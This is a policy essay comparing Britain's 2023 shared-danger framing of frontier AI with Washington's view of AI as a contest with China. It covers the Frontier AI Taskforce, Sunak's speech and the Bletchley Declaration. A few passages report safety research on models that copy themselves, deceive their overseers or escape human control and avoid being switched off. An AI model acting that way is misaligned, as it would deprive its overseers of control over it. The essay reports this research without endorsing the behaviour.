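# Britain's shared-danger view of frontier AI in 2023 and Washington's view of AI as a contest with China

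## What does it mean to frame AI as a shared danger or as a contest between states?

In 2023 the British and American governments both began to make policy for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the British called "frontier AI". The two countries are close allies, their officials talked to many of the same companies and scientists, and both governments accepted that the technology could do serious harm. But British ministers spoke chiefly of a danger to everyone, which rival states had reason to manage together, while much American policy rested on the idea that AI was a contest with China and that the main danger was China getting ahead.

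Two announcements in October 2023 show the contrast. On 17 October the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on sales of advanced chips to China. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the rules would "confront the threats to our national security" from Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. She told reporters that the aim was to limit China's access to chips that "could fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence", according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023). On 26 October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke at the Royal Society in London about the AI safety summit he would host the following week at Bletchley Park. Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's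 speech on AI* that he had invited China because AI "does not respect borders" and a serious strategy had to try to engage every leading AI power.

Officials in London and Washington described AI as both a shared danger and a contest between states, but differed in how much they emphasized each. Four days after that speech, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt mostly with managing risks at home. Sunak's government had just published an assessment by its intelligence services of what terrorists and criminals might do with AI.

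### Framing and securitization

To frame an issue is to present it so that one cause, one danger and one kind of remedy stand out. Rivalry framing treats advanced AI as a contest between states, while shared-danger framing treats it as a threat to all of them. Both can rest on true statements. AI chips have military uses, and a badly tested model could harm people in any country. A speaker who dwells on the chips leads listeners toward export controls, and one who dwells on the untested model leads them toward testing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the choice of frame has large effects on American policy, because once policymakers equate national security with leadership in AI, questions that had several legitimate answers become "binary questions of national survival", and regulation becomes very hard to argue for.

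Securitization theory explains that last step more exactly. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory, known as the Copenhagen School approach, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They proposed that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority successfully presents it as one, whatever its objective dangers. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road deaths, which far outnumber deaths from terrorism each year. Governments treat road deaths as a fact of life but have used deaths from terrorism to justify wars and mass surveillance.

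In the theory, a securitizing actor, usually a minister or another member of an elite, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The thing in danger is the referent object, most often the state or the nation. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take extraordinary measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed. Until then, the declaration is only a "securitizing move", and many such moves fail.

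Sunak's speech partly fits the securitization scheme. He had the authority, and he presented humanity as the thing in danger by quoting a statement by AI experts that put the risk of extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But he also told people not to lose sleep over it, said that some experts thought it would never happen, and promised that Britain would not rush to regulate. Securitization differs from ordinary worry in its urgency and exceptional measures, and he offered little of either. He did offer £100 million for a taskforce, an institute to test new models, and a summit.

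Raimondo's announcement comes closer, with a named adversary, a nation in danger and a ban, but her department acted under a 2018 statute and asked for public comment. Whether that counts as extraordinary depends on how strictly one defines the word. On the strict definition, the executive alone decides whether there is an emergency and how to respond. Rita Floyd, who has written on what should count as an exceptional measure, observes that few securitizations now take that form. A looser test, which suits AI better, is whether the government did something it would not have done about an ordinary commercial technology. Washington's chip controls easily meet that test. The British institute meets it more narrowly, since governments do not normally set up a new state laboratory to test private companies' software for catastrophic risks.

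The theory is weakest on the audience. The 1998 book holds that an issue becomes securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", but it gives little guidance on who the audience is or how to recognise acceptance. The survey article *'Securitization' revisited* collects criticisms of this gap, including Wæver's admission that the term needs a better definition. It also offers a useful distinction between moral support and a formal mandate. Tony Blair failed to win over the British public before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but went to war anyway because he had Parliament's vote. The same distinction shows why Sunak's task in October 2023 was harder than Raimondo's. Raimondo already had her legal powers and did not need anyone abroad to agree with her description of China, although she would want allies to copy the controls. Sunak needed other governments, including Beijing, to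 accept that they faced a common danger, and he could not compel any of them.

### Humanity as the thing in danger

Buzan and Wæver's earlier work on securitization concentrated on states and similar groups because, they argued, such groups easily come to see one another as threats, whereas a speaker who appeals on behalf of something larger struggles to find an audience. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) examines securitization above the level of the single state, which they call macrosecuritization. The thing in danger can be a bloc or a civilization, and in the case of AI it is humanity.

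Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, give one reason why appeals to protect humanity tend to lose to appeals to protect the nation. A nation has a clearly defined opponent, which strengthens its members' sense of belonging together, whereas humanity has no opponent and no world authority that can act in its name. Any response to a shared danger therefore depends on agreement among the great powers. The political scientist Nathan Sears went further, arguing from past cases that rivalry among those powers is the main reason such appeals have failed.

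The appeal to a shared danger is also open to objection. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that a powerful group can present its own interests as those of humanity and then claim emergency powers on that basis. Sunak's speech gives some grounds for this suspicion. He said that becoming a leader in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment, and that sharing the institute's work with the world was right both morally and economically. These remarks do not prove he was insincere, but they show that a government can have national reasons for speaking about a shared danger, and any explanation of Britain's choice has to allow for them.

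### Naming an adversary and naming a condition

Speakers also differ in the kind of danger they describe. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes threats, which are direct causes of harm, from risks, which are the conditions that make harm possible. Talk of threats leads to defence against whoever poses them, while talk of risks leads to long-term precaution. Corry thought the two so different that he did not call the politics of risk securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do, but the label matters little here.

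An AI model that can help design viruses can be framed as a contest between states or as a shared danger. Two invented statements, which could both be true, show the difference. The first is "China is building models that can design new viruses, and we must reach that capability before it does." The second is "Models that can design new viruses are spreading faster than anyone's ability to test them." Someone who accepts the first will want more spending on American models, fewer chips for Chinese laboratories and a good deal of secrecy, and will see little sense in discussing test methods with Beijing. Someone who accepts the second will want testing before release, checks on who orders synthetic DNA, and common standards, and will see Chinese participation as an advantage because an untested Chinese model is as dangerous as an untested American one.

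Speakers describe AI as a threat or a risk, and they apply either word to the nation or to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed twenty-five texts by American government bodies, scientific organisations and newspapers, and their classification includes an example of each combination.

| | The nation is in danger | Humanity is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-based | National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body advising the president and Congress (2019) | The extinction statement that Sunak quoted (2023) |
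| Risk-based | Biden's executive order (2023) | Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists (2024) |

The extinction statement is an awkward fit for the threat-based category. The two researchers put it there because it mentions extinction and calls for urgent action, but it names no adversary. For comparing London and Washington, whether a statement names an adversary matters more, because an adversary distinguishes a contest from a common problem.

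The frame also does not fully determine the policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of an order that American companies guard the trained parameters of their best models so that China cannot copy them. The motive is rivalry, but the same security also keeps the parameters from terrorists, which benefits everyone. They also describe states that gave up their biological weapons programmes for national reasons and only afterwards negotiated a treaty. Officials can therefore speak of rivalry while adopting a policy that reduces a shared danger, so evidence about what they said needs checking against what they did.

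### Four explanations and what each predicts

One explanation for the difference between the two governments is their position in the AI race. The United States has a realistic chance of leading the world in the most advanced AI. Britain is a middle power, with diplomatic weight and some AI capacity but no such chance. Sunak himself ranked the country third in technology, "behind only the US and China". Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, point out that Britain lacks Washington's influence over the AI companies, the European Union's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. On this view, a state in Britain's position gains little from a race but a good deal from rules and from hosting the meeting that writes them. The explanation is structural, meaning that different leaders in the same position would act alike. It therefore predicts that the difference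 will outlast changes of government, and that other middle powers, such as Canada or France, will describe AI much as Britain does.

The second explanation is that the two governments differed because of particular people, namely a prime minister interested in AI, the advisers he listened to, and their counterparts in Washington. If so, the difference should fade once they leave, though perhaps not immediately, because the bodies they create go on working after them. If British policy kept its character for a year after Sunak's departure, the reason might be Britain's place in the world, or only that the staff of the institute he created were still in their jobs.

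An institutional explanation is that officials speak as their organisation's task requires. Some evidence already supports this. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages by theme and compared how often each theme came up. In the National Security Commission's report, 10.67% of the labels concerned military matters and 3.34% concerned regulation. In Biden's executive order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. If the explanation is right, defence and trade-control bodies in both London and Washington should talk about adversaries, science ministries and safety institutes should talk about risks, and the contrast between the two governments depends on which body takes the lead.

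Some scholars define institutions more broadly. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which words occur close together in official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China. In the American texts, "safety" appeared near "robustness" and "reliability", while in the Chinese texts it appeared near "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that each system defines AI differently, according to long-standing administrative habits. They did not study Britain. If such habits explain the difference between Britain and the United States, it should last whoever governs, but the same would be true if the difference came from each country's position. Comparing only these two countries cannot show which explanation is right, though adding a middle power with a very different administrative tradition might.

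The fourth possible explanation for the difference is Britain's alliance with the United States. Britain relies on it for much of its security and for most of the leading AI models, so it may be able to differ only as far as Washington tolerates. The alliance explains the limits of the difference better than its origin. If this explanation is right, Britain will give way where Washington objects, and British language will shift when American policy does. This is hard to check because British officials who expect an objection may drop a plan before anyone in Washington hears of it, leaving little trace.

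### What two countries can show

Political scientists often compare similar cases because whatever the cases share cannot explain how they differ. Britain and the United States are both wealthy democracies with a common language and close intelligence ties, so none of these traits can explain why their governments saw AI differently. Both governments were also exposed to the same experts, and Google DeepMind, the most prominent AI laboratory in Britain, has an American owner. It would therefore be hard to argue that the British government feared catastrophe because it had heard warnings that never reached Washington.

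The design's main weakness is that many other things differ at once. In 2023 the two countries had different positions in the race, parties in office, leaders and government machinery. All four explanations fit that year, so evidence from 2023 alone cannot distinguish between them. The study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells has the same problem on a smaller scale. The commission was a security body writing in 2019, under Trump, while the executive order came from the White House in 2023, under Biden, so mandate, party and date all changed together. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that party might explain the pattern, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term, and they call the evidence inconclusive. October 2023 offers a cleaner comparison because the chip controls and the executive order came two weeks apart under one president. Party cannot explain the difference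 between those two measures, but the mandates of the two offices might, as might the fact that the measures dealt with different problems.

The best available remedy is to make more comparisons of this kind between departments of one government, between Britain and other middle powers, and above all between periods. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, while neither country's rank in the AI race changed much. But these changes came only six months apart, so their effects are hard to separate. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, weeks after Trump's return, and either the new British ministers or the new American president could account for that.

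## How did London come to treat frontier AI as a shared danger in 2023?

British policy also changed during 2023, under one prime minister and with no change in the country's rank in AI. In March, ministers wrote about AI mainly as a source of growth. By November, they had set up a state body to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. Britain's international position may explain why that role appealed to ministers, but it cannot explain why they took it up when they did.

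### A policy for growth

On 29 March, in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised to make Britain "the best place in the world to build, test and use AI technology". She ruled out new legislation for the time being because rushing into it could burden businesses. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles, initially without statutory force, that included safety, fairness and transparency. They would look at how people used AI rather than at the technology itself. Donelan gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when asked to summarise an article than when asked for medical advice.

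This approach left a gap. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is dangerous before any hospital or bank uses it, and the regulators of hospitals and banks are not responsible for it. Officials partly saw the problem, writing in the white paper that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. They raised the idea of a legal duty to report models above a certain size, but judged it "premature" to act. They mentioned existential risk in a box on risk assessment, as an example of a high-impact, low-probability danger, and added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk.

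The taskforce that later became the AISI began as part of this growth policy. On 24 April, Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are large models, trained on huge amounts of data, that can be adapted to many tasks.) According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would fund infrastructure for these models and their purchase for public services, with the aim of building "sovereign" national capability. The first pilots were due within six months. Officials cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple the rate of productivity growth. The taskforce would be modelled on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines and would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

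Safety was already part of the plan. Donelan said the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of these systems, because the public and businesses would then trust them enough to use them. This was mostly a concern about whether products work as they should, which is quite different from a concern about extinction.

### From adoption to safety

Public debate was moving faster than the government. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. According to Ritchie and colleagues, members of both houses of Parliament raised similar concerns. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones predicted that the white paper would produce only "toothless exhortation" from regulators.

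On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Eight weeks earlier, the government's AI white paper had mentioned existential risk only as an example in a box. Six days after the meeting, the same three executives signed the one-sentence extinction statement that Sunak would quote in October. They may have influenced his view, but the Government Office for Science had begun consulting experts for a study of AI's future risks in April, before he met them.

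Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, on a visit to Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the experts' warning of the previous week, and in it Sunak spoke of harnessing new technologies "for the good of humanity". He proposed to do so with "likeminded allies", and the question of inviting China came later. The government also announced that Palantir, an American data company, would base its European AI work in Britain. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported larger hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. By November Sunak had a national institute, but neither of these.

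On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the taskforce's chair. Hogarth had signed the letter calling for a pause, and had written that "we are not powerless to slow down" the race to build human-level AI. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, officials said that safety research ahead of the summit would be a key focus in the coming months, and that the leading companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth took the job unpaid and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models.

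Ministers never announced that they had dropped the taskforce's original purpose, and they went on describing the same £100 million in two ways. A written statement published by UK Parliament in September described it as money to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI". That month a government representative, quoted in O'Callaghan's *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats*, called it more money for AI safety than any other government had committed. That claim counted as safety spending a sum that ministers had first promised largely for infrastructure and procurement. But the spending itself had changed by then. Hogarth told a House of Lords committee on 12 September that the taskforce had spent mainly on hiring researchers.

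### What the taskforce did

On 7 September the government renamed its AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, using "frontier" for models that might be able to severely threaten public safety and global security. By late October officials were defining frontier AI by ability alone, as general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced of the day. The second definition is easier to apply because nobody has to show that a model is dangerous before testing it.

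Hogarth had found one researcher in the science department with experience of frontier AI, a doctoral student named Nitarshan Rajkumar who had paused his studies to join. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) measured its growth by adding up its researchers' years of experience in the field, which had risen from three to fifty in eleven weeks. Hogarth told the Lords that the fifty years represented ten people, and that private companies would pay such people ten times as much. Early recruits included Yarin Gal of Oxford, who kept his university post. In its second report, published on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave a total of 150 years and announced that Jade Leung, who had led work at OpenAI on governing human-level AI, had joined. These totals show that a government could attract specialists, which many people had doubted, but they do not measure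 how well those specialists could test a model.

Three of the first advisory board's seven members held national security posts. They were Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions; Matt Clifford, the vice-chair and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit; and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who represented frontline public services. Hogarth argued for this mix because companies had been trying to work out by themselves whether their software could help someone mount a cyberattack or a biological attack, while the state employed people who had spent their careers defending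 against both.

The taskforce did much of its early technical work through outside organisations, eleven by the end of October. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether the models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyberattacks, and Apollo Research worked on models that deceive the people overseeing them. For the first day of the summit, the researchers prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

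Britain got access to the models more slowly than ministers implied. Sunak said on 26 October that the companies "have already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". Four days later the taskforce wrote that it had been working with the companies "to secure" the access they had promised in June. Both statements may be true if only some companies had provided access. Because access was voluntary, the companies could decide when to provide it.

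Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, which he announced in the October speech and launched at the summit. The taskforce said the institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. At Bletchley, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported in February that the institute had begun to test unreleased models and had taken on 23 technical researchers.

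### The October speech and the papers behind it

A month before Sunak spoke, his deputy took the argument to the United Nations. In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, Dowden (2023) said the main risks of frontier AI came from misuse, "misadventure" (accident) and "misalignment with human objectives". He said governments had always regulated earlier inventions after the event, but that rules for AI had to develop alongside the technology.

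At the Royal Society, Sunak listed the dangers of AI roughly from the more familiar to the more extreme. AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. Terrorists could use it to spread fear, and criminals could use it for fraud, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of a superintelligent system altogether. Most of these dangers threatened his listeners, and he repeatedly promised to "keep you safe". Only the last threatened humanity. In securitization terms, the speech had two referent objects, or things under threat, and Sunak moved between them without saying so.

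Sunak proposed to study the risks before legislating. The AI Safety Institute would test models, because the companies were otherwise "marking their own homework". The summit would seek a first international statement on the nature of the risks, and an expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would publish a report on the state of the science. He refused to "rush to regulate", partly because of the presumption in favour of innovation that ministers had set out in March, and partly because, he now argued, governments could not sensibly write laws about something they did not yet understand.

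That second reason makes the policy of testing first and legislating later coherent. The policy's weakness was that testing depended on companies' goodwill, when a law could have required them to cooperate. Ministers had suggested a legal reporting duty in the white paper but did not impose one, while Biden's executive order imposed one on American developers. Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, called for binding requirements and mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" who had warned of threats to the nation's way of life and then declined to act quickly. In February 2024 the government predicted that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable systems, but it proposed none of its own.

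The UK government published three papers to accompany the speech. The outside reviewers of the main one, *Frontier AI*, included Bengio and Christiano, both members of the taskforce's board. For the second, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), the Government Office for Science drew on interviews and other exchanges with more than fifty experts. The third, a security assessment titled *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, forecast that AI would amplify existing risks by 2025 more than create wholly new ones. Officials marked the first two as not being government policy. Hogarth later wrote that, in the process, the government had taken the unusual step of publishing previously classified information.

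The officials were more guarded than the ministers. In the study of future risks, they found too little evidence to rule out that frontier AI could threaten humanity's existence, but reported that many experts thought this highly unlikely. They reasoned that AI systems would first have to outpace the measures meant to contain them, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The experts' estimates of when human-level AI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it never would.

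The officials also urged caution about the industry's own warnings. Companies competing for investment have an incentive to make their models seem powerful, and the officials thought this "highly likely to influence" what industry figures said in public and in private. Sunak, by contrast, had argued that leaders should take the risks seriously because so many of the biggest developers were warning of them. Dowden had gone further and told the UN that governments would ignore "this expert consensus" at their citizens' peril. Hundreds of experts had agreed, in a one-sentence statement, that extinction risk was a priority, but a person can think a disaster improbable and still want governments to guard against it. The government's own study showed much less agreement about how likely the disaster was than Dowden's phrase suggested.

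### National security without an enemy state

Britain treated frontier AI as a national security matter as well as a shared danger. Intelligence officials sat on the taskforce's board and contributed to the papers, and Sunak justified the institute partly by saying that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. His speech warned of harm from terrorists and criminals, and in the extreme case from the AI system itself, but not from a rival state.

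British officials still saw hostile states as a threat. The taskforce introduced Keast-Butler as someone who had helped to counter "malign foreign powers", and Dowden spoke at the UN of states using AI to suppress their own people. He also said that companies and countries had entered a "globally competitive race", and that it was important to build testing capacity "in liberal, democratic countries". But he argued that because nobody could stop the race, governments had to agree on the risks quickly, and that the most important actions would be international. In the shared-danger view, the adversaries were terrorists and criminals, so Britain could invite China to its summit, and did, despite distrusting Beijing.

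The taskforce's place in government may also have mattered. The machine-learning professor Neil Lawrence, who appeared with Hogarth before the Lords committee, accepted that security was a current concern but wondered why the work was not in the Ministry of Defence. He pointed out that the United States had a task force purely for defence, led by the deputy secretary of defense. Britain's was in the science ministry, alongside officials responsible for research and online safety. The contrast fits the institutional explanation, but it compares only two bodies, and they had different jobs.

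### Did the extreme risks crowd out the present ones?

The earliest detailed criticism came at the same hearing, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Baroness Harding observed that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She doubted that AI researchers alone could design good safeguards, and reminded Hogarth that Mary Warnock, who had led Britain's inquiry into embryo research, was a philosopher. Hogarth asked for patience and said there would be more appointments. He called the order of work "a sequencing challenge". People in the field were reporting potentially serious increases in some security risks, so the taskforce had started with those and would build up other areas in parallel. He also rejected the idea that security was remote from everyday life, citing WannaCry, the ransomware attack that had disrupted more than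 eighty health service trusts and cost £90 million.

By late October the complaint was much more widespread. PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit* reported that more than a hundred civil society organisations had signed a letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity" dominated by narrow interests. Trade unions objected that employers were already using AI in hiring and firing decisions, yet workers had no proper representation at the summit. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, said automated decisions by British public bodies were exposing citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the summit was largely about models that did not exist yet. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee,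 also worried that a focus on global frontier risks would distract from bias and misinformation at home.

The charge that extreme risks displaced attention to present harms is stronger for some decisions than for others. Ministers had decided against a new AI law in March, before extreme risks dominated the discussion, so those risks cannot be the original reason why Britain passed no new law on biased algorithms. They did affect who advised the government, who attended the summit and how the taskforce spent its money. Officials at the Government Office for Science called the importance of reducing present harms "very substantial", but did not discuss those harms in detail because other publications already covered them. That is reasonable for one study, but if every new body reasons the same way, the taskforce's £100 million goes to extreme risks and present harms are left to the existing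 regulators.

A government interested only in publicity would have had little reason to leave behind a laboratory with a research programme, but the suspicion that publicity was a motive had some basis. PoliticsHome reported talk of the summit as a potential "legacy" for Sunak, whose party was behind in the polls, and he was to end it with a public conversation with Elon Musk. Ministers also often used the phrase "world's first".

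Ministers answered the criticism partly by widening the agenda. Birtwhistle acknowledged that over the summer they had added misinformation on a scale that might affect democracy to the summit's scope. Sunak said that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, and the taskforce hired Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on evaluating social harms. By February 2024 the institute had made societal impacts one of its four areas of testing, under Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist. Its work on misuse focused on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. By then Chowdhury had given up her post as a research director, and Hogarth said that she and the institute would find other ways to work together.

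## Why did Britain invite China, and on what terms?

When Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, his office spoke of inviting "like-minded" countries, which suggested that China would be left out. The next day senior Conservative MPs asked him to invite China, as Devlin (2023) reported in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*. Tobias Ellwood, the chair of the Commons defence committee, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted strict international rules, which he thought needed everyone's support from the start. Alicia Kearns, the chair of the foreign affairs committee, also wanted global standards, and wanted Britain to learn more about what Chinese AI could do.

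Some reasons for inviting China depend more on Beijing's good faith than others do. Rules on AI research protect nobody if China signs and then ignores them, but a host can learn something from a Chinese delegation even if Beijing never keeps a promise.

### The government's argument

The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed on 19 September that Britain had invited China. According to HuffPost UK, he said ministers could not keep the public safe from AI if they excluded one of the leading nations in the technology. He also restated the government's China policy, which was to protect British institutions and infrastructure, "align with partners", and engage with Beijing where that served the national interest. Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, made both points to Parliament on 17 October in a written answer, *China* (Scully, 2023).

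Sunak defended the invitation on similar grounds in his October speech, but his AI minister, Jonathan Berry (Viscount Camrose), explained the reasoning more fully. In City A.M.'s *UK minister*, Berry said the world could not have "a Chinese method" of making AI safe and another method everywhere else, because "that would not be safe". On the shared-danger view, an untested Chinese model threatens people in Britain as much as an untested American one.

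Berry said the summit was about "the safety of our species", and he separated this from work on advancing the technology, which Britain would share only with allies. The two are hard to separate in practice, because findings about how a model might help someone build a weapon would also interest a hostile government. At Bletchley, Britain kept the practical work on testing among its partners as well.

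### Objections from Conservative MPs

Cleverly confirmed the invitation at a bad time. News had emerged the week before that police had arrested a Conservative parliamentary researcher earlier in the year on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied the allegations, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, then warned that suspected Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people, as Horsfall recalled in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak".

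On 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech, his predecessor Liz Truss published a letter asking him to withdraw the invitation. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quoted the letter. Truss wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", and that the government should have followed the precedent of its 2020 decision to remove Huawei's equipment from British 5G networks. She argued that nobody could reasonably expect China to keep any agreement made at such a summit.

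Truss described China as an adversary. Her account of Beijing's motives may be accurate, but it does not address the danger to everyone that Berry had described, since a government that builds AI to control its people can still fear losing control of the AI. Her point about broken promises is stronger and would have been a serious objection to a treaty with limits that China could secretly exceed, but the text China eventually signed contained no such limits. The comparison with Huawei is weaker, because equipment inside a national network gives a supplier a kind of access that two days of meetings do not.

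Not all Conservative critics of Beijing shared Liz Truss's objection to the invitation. Bob Seely, who had pushed for a tougher line on China, called it "broadly good news" (Forrest and Devlin 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). He accepted that China might study what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut it out before the conversation had begun.

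Sunak did not have to change British policy on China to send the invitation. *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, pointed out that the government's review of foreign and security policy earlier in 2023 had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" while leaving room for "open, constructive and predictable relations". Chatham House also saw an advantage for Britain in the invitation, since several G7 leaders were expected to stay away and a Chinese delegation would make the summit matter more. Sunak wanted Britain to act as an intermediary between the United States, China and the European Union, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

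### What allied governments said

Allied officials said little in public about the invitation. The clearest statement came from the American ambassador in London, Jane Hartley, who distanced Washington from the decision without condemning it. "This is the UK invitation, this is not the US", she told Reuters on the eve of the summit.

While ministers were still considering whether to involve China, Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a machine-written news digest, reported resistance from Japan, the United States and the European Union, and said Britain might confine China to policy discussions to avoid upsetting them. The digest quoted no official from any of the three, so it is weak evidence of what they objected to or how strongly. All three took part in the summit. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the president of the European Commission,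 Ursula von der Leyen, attended on the second day, and The National (2023) reported that Japan would join by video link.

Before the summit, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI warned in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that China's presence might make other states less keen to take part, increase disagreement, and stop participants from discussing some topics freely. They thought smaller side meetings would reduce these problems.

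Britain adopted much the same solution. The UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), set aside the second day for a "small group" around Sunak and a parallel meeting of ministers under Donelan. The government published it on 16 October, ten days before Truss's letter, so her protest cannot have caused the arrangement. Pressure from allies might have, but so might Britain's own policy, since Cleverly had already spoken of engaging with China and aligning with partners.

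### The Bletchley Declaration

Ministers were not sure that China would attend until the summit opened on 1 November, as Sunak admitted. Chatham House thought Beijing was keeping open the option of a late withdrawal after Washington tightened its chip controls. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, who shared the stage at the opening session with US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. She had announced the chip controls two weeks earlier. In her speech (Raimondo 2023, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*), she described AI as "one of the most important challenges facing us all". She also used the visit to announce an American safety institute.

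The participants then spent the day in discussion groups on the four dangers covered in the taskforce's demonstrations, and on what companies, governments and scientists should do. China Daily reported that officials had settled the summit's main text before the opening, so the participants did not have to negotiate it.

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". That harm could be deliberate, if people misused a model, or accidental, if a model did not follow human intentions. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

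This was close to what London had asked for. Two weeks earlier, Fortune (2023) had published a Bloomberg report on a British draft that warned of "catastrophic harm" and singled out the same two fields. Britain therefore kept its description of the danger through negotiations with both Washington and Beijing, although the final text did not mention extinction, which Sunak had raised in his speech.

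The signatories made only modest commitments, despite the declaration's language about danger. They agreed to identify risks of common concern and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Each country would develop its own policies, "collaborating as appropriate", and the signatories acknowledged that approaches might differ according to national circumstances and laws. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. No government had to test a model, pass a law or report to anyone, so China and the United States could both sign without changing anything they were doing.

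In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that some people had opposed inviting China, that others had said he would never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong." But Truss had predicted that China would not keep its word, not that it would refuse to sign, and the declaration contained too few obligations to test that prediction.

### The agreement on testing

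On the second day a smaller group agreed on something more practical. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain, together with the European Union, agreed on the importance of working with AI developers to test the next generation of models. The developers were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. (These ten names amount to nine companies, since Google owns Google DeepMind.)

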